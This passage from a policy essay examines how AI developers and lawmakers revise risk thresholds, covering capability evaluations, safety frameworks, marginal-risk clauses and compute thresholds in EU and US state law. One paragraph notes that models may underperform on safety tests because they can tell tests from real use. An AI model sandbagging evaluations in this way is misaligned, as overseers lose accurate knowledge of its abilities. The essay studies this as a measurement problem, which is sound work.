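A risk budget suits cases where the regulator is fairly sure of the danger but has yet to decide how long to allow for the remedy. It could also work outside aviation. In the earlier example of a catch limit that should fall from 100 to 60, three equal steps allowed a total excess of 40 units, while a faster phase-in with limits of 73 and 60 allowed 13. A manager with a budget of 20 units would have to reject the slower plan, even if the fleet preferred it.

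Averaging and dead bands suit estimates that are noisy but roughly right over time. Averaging is better when even a moderate error is harmful and the threshold can easily change every year. A dead band is better when even a small change takes a lot of work, such as rewriting a building code. An agency that uses both should narrow the band, because averaging has already removed some of the noise.

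A budget can also limit the delay that averaging causes. In the bank example, a lasting change left the bank one percentage point short for a year. If the Federal Reserve allowed a shortfall of no more than half a point for a year, or one point for six months, it would have to impose the rest of the increase halfway through the year. It would first need to judge whether the jump was real, perhaps by running the new scenario on the previous year's balance sheet. If the result was almost the same, the jump would have come from the scenario, and the Federal Reserve would have little reason to hurry.

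## Revising capability thresholds at AI companies

An aviation regulator can use data from millions of flight hours to estimate how dangerous a faulty valve is. AI developers have no comparable record of attacks that used their models to make biological weapons. Rather than wait for such attacks, they have to estimate the danger from tests and compare the result with a threshold they set themselves.

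### How a developer tests a model

A capability threshold is usually a sentence or two of text. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly, so staff choose tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network. They measure how often the model succeeds and judge whether it could do the same in a real attack.

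Good tasks are expensive to write, so a test may contain only a few. If a model completes 14 out of 20, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range would be 60% to 78%.

Strong models also saturate tests, meaning that they complete nearly every task. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, so two models with perfect scores may differ greatly. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that models have saturated the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability.

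The setup of a safety test, such as the tools a model can use and how many attempts it gets, can affect the score as much as the model does. If a model scored 70% on the standard setup and 95% on a setup adapted to it, whether it had crossed an 80% threshold would depend on which setup was used.

When testing for misuse, the relevant setup is the best one a determined attacker could build. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success has an 89% chance of getting one. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. It gave seven companies scores of 10% or less for how they allow for later improvements, such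 as extra training or better tools.

A model may also perform below its true ability, for instance because it can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and adding more tasks would not correct this error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice corporate network on which researchers test models' ability to carry out a 32-step attack. Every attack starts from the same foothold inside the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in. Anterola, Ball and colleagues warn against treating success on the test as a direct estimate of success in real crime.

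In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic handled this uncertainty with an explicit sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. It dropped the number in 2024 because its methods could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Staff now have to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold. This is more honest than a number nobody could verify, but difficulty in measuring the uncertainty is a reason for a wider margin, and outsiders can no longer see how wide the margin is.

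### Safeguards without proof that a model has crossed

A company may have to strengthen its safeguards when its estimate of a model's ability rises, even if the threshold stays the same. It does not need to be sure that the model has crossed the threshold. Under the quantile rule, a chance above 10% that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the safeguards if unprotected use of a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as needless safeguards on a harmless one.

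In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include security measures and filters against weapons-related requests, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

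Later that year, Anthropic made a similar commitment about AI research. Its policy required a written case about the risk of sabotage by any model that crossed a certain threshold of research ability. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to write such reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report anyway. It said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

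Activating safeguards as a precaution has drawbacks. People who cannot tell "we could not rule out that the model can do this" from "the model can do this" may come to take both claims less seriously. Once the safeguards are on, companies also have less reason to find out what the model can do, although they need to know this to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### The AI research threshold in 2026

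Anthropic spent much of 2026 on its threshold for automated AI research. The company worries that AI could speed up its own development and so make every other danger arrive sooner. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

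Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply models' effective size by nine each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called the report's evidence inadequate. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the model's release, too late to inform the decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that staff surveys are hard to calibrate,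 and that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automates it.

By August, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company thought this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR examined a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

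Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told investors this, the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

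METR's own figures support the company's decision. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and that AI's growing role in research might explain about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without that contribution would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The figures are not conclusive, because the threshold concerns AI abilities overall and METR measured only certain tasks.

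Counting expected progress as well as observed progress gives the company time to prepare, which is useful when safeguards take months to build. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid reaching the threshold could choose a lower forecast. METR's access to unpublished data is therefore an important check on the company's forecasts.

### Redefining the threshold

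A company can also change how it defines its threshold. Some readers of Anthropic's AI research threshold had taken "doubling" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, which is harder to reach because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make twice as much progress. Anthropic revised the threshold in July.

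The July revision concerned what would happen if progress was slowing for other reasons. Suppose that without AI tools, models would now grow threefold a year in effective terms instead of ninefold, and that AI tools restore the ninefold growth. AI would then have doubled the pace from what it would have been without them, since two threefold steps make nine. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because progress might only continue at its old pace. That makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but less sense for finding out when AI has taken over much of the research.

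Google DeepMind changed several definitions in September 2025. Its AI research threshold had used doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Without that example, an outsider can hardly check whether progress has accelerated "substantially". Stelling and colleagues add that the company merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without any.

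DeepMind's explanation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) was that sharper definitions would identify the threats that need the strictest measures. The same update also tightened the framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and by extending safety reviews to large internal uses of models with advanced research abilities. In April 2026, DeepMind introduced lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to detect less extreme risks sooner, but these do not restore the numbers that the company removed.

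OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and it now has two levels of cyber capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the criteria for both. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

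The same rewrite removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under its framework, five months before DeepMind added manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagreed about which harms belong in such a framework, a disagreement that more testing would not settle.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still tests for cyber abilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the policy would not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

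### Changing the safeguards behind a threshold

The third kind of revision changes what happens when a model crosses a threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the standard for the first time. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this risk. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it just as the stricter requirement was about to apply.

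Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or release models above a threshold unless it had adequate safeguards. It now keeps a list of measures that it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

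The reasoning is that if one company paused, less careful developers might set the pace. The company does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the competitors near its level have stronger protections. It acknowledges that it may often be unable to tell whether either condition holds.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. DeepMind's 2025 update likewise allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors'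 models.

These clauses depend on marginal risk, the extra danger from one model in a world that already contains others. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each company limits the expected harm its model may add to $1 billion a year. Each model adds $0.9 billion a year beyond what earlier models make possible. No company exceeds its limit, but together the models add $4.5 billion a year. If every company measured harm against a world without AI, the second release would exceed the limit.

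Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses of this kind could weaken standards across the industry, because each company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader concern that new AI safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it.

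Developers reasonably argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the right measure of how much difference one release will make, but it is not enough to judge whether the total danger is acceptable. A company should therefore report both marginal and total risk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

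Safeguards can also turn out to be weaker than a company thought. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors. It retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but after the discovery it considered other undetected problems in its safeguards more likely.

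### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues want companies to calculate risk instead of relying on test scores alone. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertain quantities. For phishing, the quantities could include how convincing a model's messages are, how many criminals use it and how well email filters work. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities linked to it, so a new test result changes the estimate of overall harm.

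A network can also keep analysts from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose experts estimate a 20% chance that a model could carry out a real attack. The model then passes two tests, each four times as likely to be passed by a model with that ability as by one without it. If the tests are independent, the probability rises to 80%. If the second is only a rewritten version of the first, the probability should rise only to 50%. Analysts who use a network have to state which links they believe exist, so others can challenge them.

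The weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Researchers can check many of them against data when attacks are common, as with phishing. For attacks that have never happened, a network's answer may look precise but rest mostly on experts' guesses.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all companies would share, though any company could be stricter. For misuse, they would base it on the harm that a model is expected to add:

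expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The following example uses invented numbers for one type of attack on companies.

| | Without AI | With the model publicly available |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
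| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then stealing the data | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $2.25 billion |

The model adds $1.25 billion of harm a year, so it would exceed a limit of $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own servers. If it were 0.2 for access limited to approved customers, the added harm would be $0.25 billion, within the limit. If it were 3 for publishing the model for anyone to download and modify, the added harm would be $3.75 billion. The company could therefore meet the limit by restricting access, without making the model less capable.

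The result is very sensitive to the stage estimates. The added harm would be about $2 billion if the model's chance of success at every stage were a tenth higher than in the table, and $0.64 billion if it were a tenth lower. Few tests could measure these chances accurately enough to tell whether the added harm would exceed the $1 billion limit. If a company's estimate had a σ of 0.5 and the company wanted no more than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, its best estimate would need to be below about $0.53 billion.

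Nobody could check the estimate against total losses from cybercrime either. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of $500 billion a year for global harm, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1.25 billion would be undetectable within that range. It would be more practical to check the parts of the estimate, for example by comparing predicted and actual success rates at each stage of reported attacks.

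The method is not ready to be used to set legal limits. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber values as illustrative, and found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they propose measuring progress directly, by establishing the normal trend and checking whether a model departs from it. They argue that such a threshold would already cover the language all three companies use.

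Even a rough calculation would make revisions easier to understand. If a company raised its limit from $1 billion to $2 billion, everyone could see that it had accepted more risk. If it kept the limit but lowered its estimate of the chance of success at one stage, others could ask for the evidence. With the present wording, people often can't tell which of these has happened.

### Whether companies loosen thresholds as models approach them

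Critics suspect that companies keep their promises only until doing so requires sacrifice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed the abandoned commitments among reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model and filtering biological requests aggressively.

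Developers say their first thresholds were guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later the company said it had chosen this threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. It changed the policy so that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead.

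Anthropic also found that models could spend a long time near a threshold without clearly crossing it, a "zone of ambiguity" described in *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would prompt the whole industry to act together, but they did not.

Competition is a different justification for revising a threshold, because it does not depend on the old threshold being wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI judges in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That is fair, but people who trusted the original promise still lost something, and a company that admits it would not have paused gives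 them a reason to trust its next promise less.

The main changes went in both directions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-copying threshold into a prompt for more tests | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion under its framework | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
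| September 2025 | DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold and reviews of internal use | Tighter |
| September 2025 | DeepMind removes numbers from its cyber and AI research thresholds | Less precise |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Looser |
| April 2026 | DeepMind adds lower levels that give earlier warning | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes AI progress that only offsets a slowdown | Looser |

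In November 2026, four months after narrowing its AI research threshold, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, although it could have cited its newest model as grounds for saying it had not. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case. But Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so the announcement had fewer consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier. Later that month it did delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

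The timing of a revision doesn't by itself show whether a company is correcting a threshold or escaping its own rules. A company that wanted to escape its rules would loosen a threshold as its models approached it, but an honest company might also make most of its corrections then, because it learns most about a danger once models are close enough to test.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. If early thresholds were honest guesses, some should have proved too loose, and companies should have tightened them as models came close. A company can reasonably loosen a cautious threshold when better evidence justifies a smaller safety margin, as with the fishing limits discussed earlier. But this is a weak defence for AI companies at present, because their tests become less informative as models saturate them.

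### What a useful record would contain

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and DeepMind both weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. For example, xAI had said it "would" take certain steps, then changed this to "may". A company that weakens its wording may not have become less careful in practice, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or is retreating from its commitments. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the 12 companies, but it was only 34%. The reviewers cite Anthropic's public explanation of the 2026 rewrite as evidence that greater openness is possible.

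Anthropic publishes its old policies and a dated list of changes, with reasons for many of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps former safety goals with their original wording and target dates, so readers can see whether the company met a goal or quietly replaced it. One goal was to build a better system for finding ways around its filters by January 2027, and Anthropic finished it in October 2026.

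Two further entries for each change would help to settle the dispute over loosening. A company should state how close its best model was to the old threshold at the time, and report that model's result under both the old and new definitions. If the model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the change affected a real decision and needs strong evidence. If the model was far from both, the company had little to gain from loosening.

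Outside experts could then judge the reasons for each change without knowing how close the company's models were to the threshold. If they usually approved the looser definitions, that would support the developers' account. If they approved changes to distant thresholds but rejected most changes that spared a company new safeguards, the critics would have a much stronger case. The experts might sometimes guess which models were involved, so they should also review some changes that companies considered but did not make.

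A company could make its good faith more credible by keeping the old safeguards until such a review was complete. The delay would do little harm if the old threshold was only slightly too strict, and it would prevent a company from loosening a threshold just in time to release a model. Reviewers with METR's level of access could check the test results under both definitions even if the company had to keep some of the results secret.

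## Revising compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds instead of tests of a model's abilities. They set these thresholds by the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model.

### The thresholds and who can change them

Under *Art 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it writes itself but the European Parliament or the member governments can block. There is no fixed schedule for these changes. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is just as capable.

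In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It took public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August the official register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report yet.

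New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois adopted the figure too.

| | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | When necessary |
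| California | 10^26 | The Legislature | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 | The Legislature | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes |

California could have had a faster procedure. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set a new threshold by regulation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Early drafts of the present law gave the attorney general a similar power. Legislators removed it, and any update now needs their approval, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Elected politicians therefore still decide who must comply, but every change takes at least some months longer.

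The United States also has a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models. The executive order that created it sets no numerical threshold and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The director could presumably revise a threshold much faster than a legislature.

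### Why the same trends support opposite changes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations would perform as well as one that had previously needed 10^26. California's law would cover the older model but not the newer one.

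The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This supports lowering the threshold, because it shows that a developer can fall outside the law and still take less care than those inside it. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because a model with poor safeguards is a catastrophic risk only if it can also do great harm.

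Computation is getting cheaper and companies are spending more on it, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". A law written for a few leading companies could end up covering many ordinary ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

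The two arguments assume different purposes for the threshold. If it is meant to mark a dangerous level of ability, it should fall as algorithms improve, however many models are above it, because two hundred models that could help someone make a biological weapon are more worrying than five. If it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it should rise with the amount of computation leading developers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year.

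Here is where a threshold of 10^26 would be after two years under each purpose.

| Purpose | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|
| Mark a constant level of ability (computation needed halves every 8 months) | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| No change | 1 × 10^26 |
| Keep pace with notable models (4.1-fold growth a year) | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 130, so lawmakers cannot settle the dispute with better data until they agree on a purpose.

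Both laws lean towards covering only the most advanced models. California's department must ensure that the definition "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that reading, both thresholds should rise. But both laws exist to prevent serious harm, and a model does not become safer because a competitor releases a better one. California's legislators recognised this problem, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, which might call for further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

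A law could use two thresholds instead of one. The lower one would mark a level of ability, fall over time and bring light duties such as reporting incidents. The higher one would rise with the frontier and bring expensive duties such as outside testing. The state laws already do something similar, since only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a smaller developer above the compute threshold has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore cost small companies less than it might seem.

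### How fast a constant-ability threshold falls

The eight-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or 4.5 to 14.3 before rounding. If the halving time is h months, a threshold that marks a constant level of ability should be, after t months,

starting threshold × 2^(−t/h)

| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
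|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1/6 | 1/40 | 1/256 |
| 8 months | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 14.3 months | 1/1.8 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The fastest and slowest rates give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 3.5 after one year and about 45 after three. A forecast of the right threshold is therefore useful for a year or two but not for a decade.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a different estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months, slightly slower than any rate in the interval. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about a third of its starting value in two years.

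*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a more basic doubt about whether a single rate exists. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older type of neural network, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save a larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may have come from developers training ever larger models rather than from the passage of time. If so, a small developer that has used the same amount of computation for years has gained less than the eight-month figure implies, and a threshold falling at that rate would become stricter than intended. The evidence involves extrapolation from small experiments, so it is a reason to check the rate at each scale before relying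 on it.

It is plausible, however, that the true halving time is now shorter than eight months, for two reasons. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, but many recent gains have come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Their data also end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research into better algorithms.

### Putting the drift on a schedule

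The compute threshold that corresponds to a given level of ability changes over time, so lawmakers can partly predict its revisions, whereas revisions to an estimate of a fixed quantity should be unpredictable. They can expect the right threshold to be lower next year, even if they don't know by how much. They can write the expected fall into the law and use each review to correct the rate.

Suppose a law lowers a threshold of 10^26 by 23% every quarter, or by half every eight months. After two years, the threshold is 1.25 × 10^25. If a review then finds that the true halving time was 4.5 months, the threshold has to fall by another factor of 5. If it was 14.3 months, the threshold can rise by a factor of 2.5. A frozen threshold would have to fall by a factor of 40 in the first case and 3 in the second. The schedule still leaves an error, which can go in either direction, but the error is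 much smaller than with a frozen threshold if progress was fast.

The longer a compute threshold goes unrevised, the larger the cut needed to correct it. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds both date from 2023, the second from a presidential order that a later president revoked. To mark the same level of ability as they did then, they would have to fall by 83% to more than 99%. A cut that large would subject many more developers to the law at once, all with objections, which makes it easier for legislators to leave the threshold alone for another year. Having to pass a law for each revision adds to the delay. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a recommended threshold that takes a year to become law is too loose by a factor of 2.8 when it takes effect.

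Alongside its compute threshold, SB 1047 proposed a threshold in dollars that would have been adjusted for inflation every year without a new vote. A schedule for adjusting compute thresholds would be harder to agree on, because nobody publishes an official rate of algorithmic progress the way statistical agencies publish inflation rates. A state could ask its technology department to publish one, and could limit how much the threshold can change each year in case the department makes a mistake.

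### What a moving line costs companies

A company may plan a large training run more than a year ahead and will want to know which duties will apply. Bertuzzi describes the EU's problem as reconciling adaptable rules with legal predictability. California's department likewise has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

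A published schedule does well on the first two. A developer planning to start a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations nine months from now can look up the threshold for that date. The law should apply the threshold in force when training starts, since otherwise a run could begin below the threshold and finish above it. Discretionary updates are harder to plan for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that regular reviews, set procedures and consistent timelines can limit the uncertainty, provided that the agency in charge has the expertise and money to do the work.

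States could also end up with different thresholds. If California lowered its figure to 10^25 and New York and Illinois did not, only California's law would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring note that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a company would probably have to follow the strictest one. California's department must also take federal thresholds into account, and adopt a federal definition where it fits the purposes of the state's law. A single national figure would remove the inconsistency, but a slow or mistaken revision would then affect the whole country.

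### What the count leaves out

Even a perfectly adjusted threshold measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. A company can improve a trained model's answers by letting it work for longer or try a task many times, and this computation does not count towards the training total. Two copies of the same model may therefore have the same legal status even if one uses a thousand times as much computation to run. The state laws do count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so they cover a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of original training and 2 × 10^25 of later training.

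Computation is also only loosely linked to harm. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that computation should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would be enough to put a model under stricter rules, but a small one would not exempt it if tests showed dangerous abilities. The EU comes close to this, because the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold. California legislators, however, excluded all models below the threshold, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

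If the EU's compute threshold is too high, officials can still apply the rules to individual dangerous models that fall below it, as long as they know about them. California would have to change its law first. It therefore has more reason than the EU to keep its threshold up to date, but its procedure for doing so is slower.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably argue that no other measure is available so early. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists. This supports using computation to decide which models to examine more closely, but not treating the rest as safe.

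California may soon regulate another use of computing power. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel also recommended letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could do this by capping the computing power a company gives AI systems for research. None of this is law yet. Such a cap would also allow more research over time, because better models would get more done with the same computing power.

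### International caps on training

The thresholds above trigger duties, but some people want to ban large training runs altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' figure, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A technical body could revise the limits as methods improved. No country has adopted the draft.

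A compute cap needs revision more than a reporting threshold does. If a reporting threshold is too high, the government doesn't receive some documents, whereas a cap that is too high may let someone build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a cap fixed at 10^24 operations would allow models as capable as today's 10^26-operation models after about four and a half years. Across the published interval for the halving time, this could take from two and a half to eight years.

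The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would slow the drift and reduce the need for cuts. If much of the past progress in efficiency depended on larger training runs, the cap itself would also slow progress. But research is harder to observe than computation, and the technical body would have to judge how well the restrictions were working. If secret research continued, its estimate of the halving time would be too long and the cap too loose.

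Repeated cuts also make a cap harder to enforce. Suppose a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations then needs about 32,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 needs about 320. If a cap of 10^24 were halved every eight months, inspectors would have to find groups of about 40 chips after two years and 5 after four. Countries could delay this problem by tracking every chip from the factory, but at some point lowering the cap would no longer prevent anything, and the agreement would depend on its restrictions on research.
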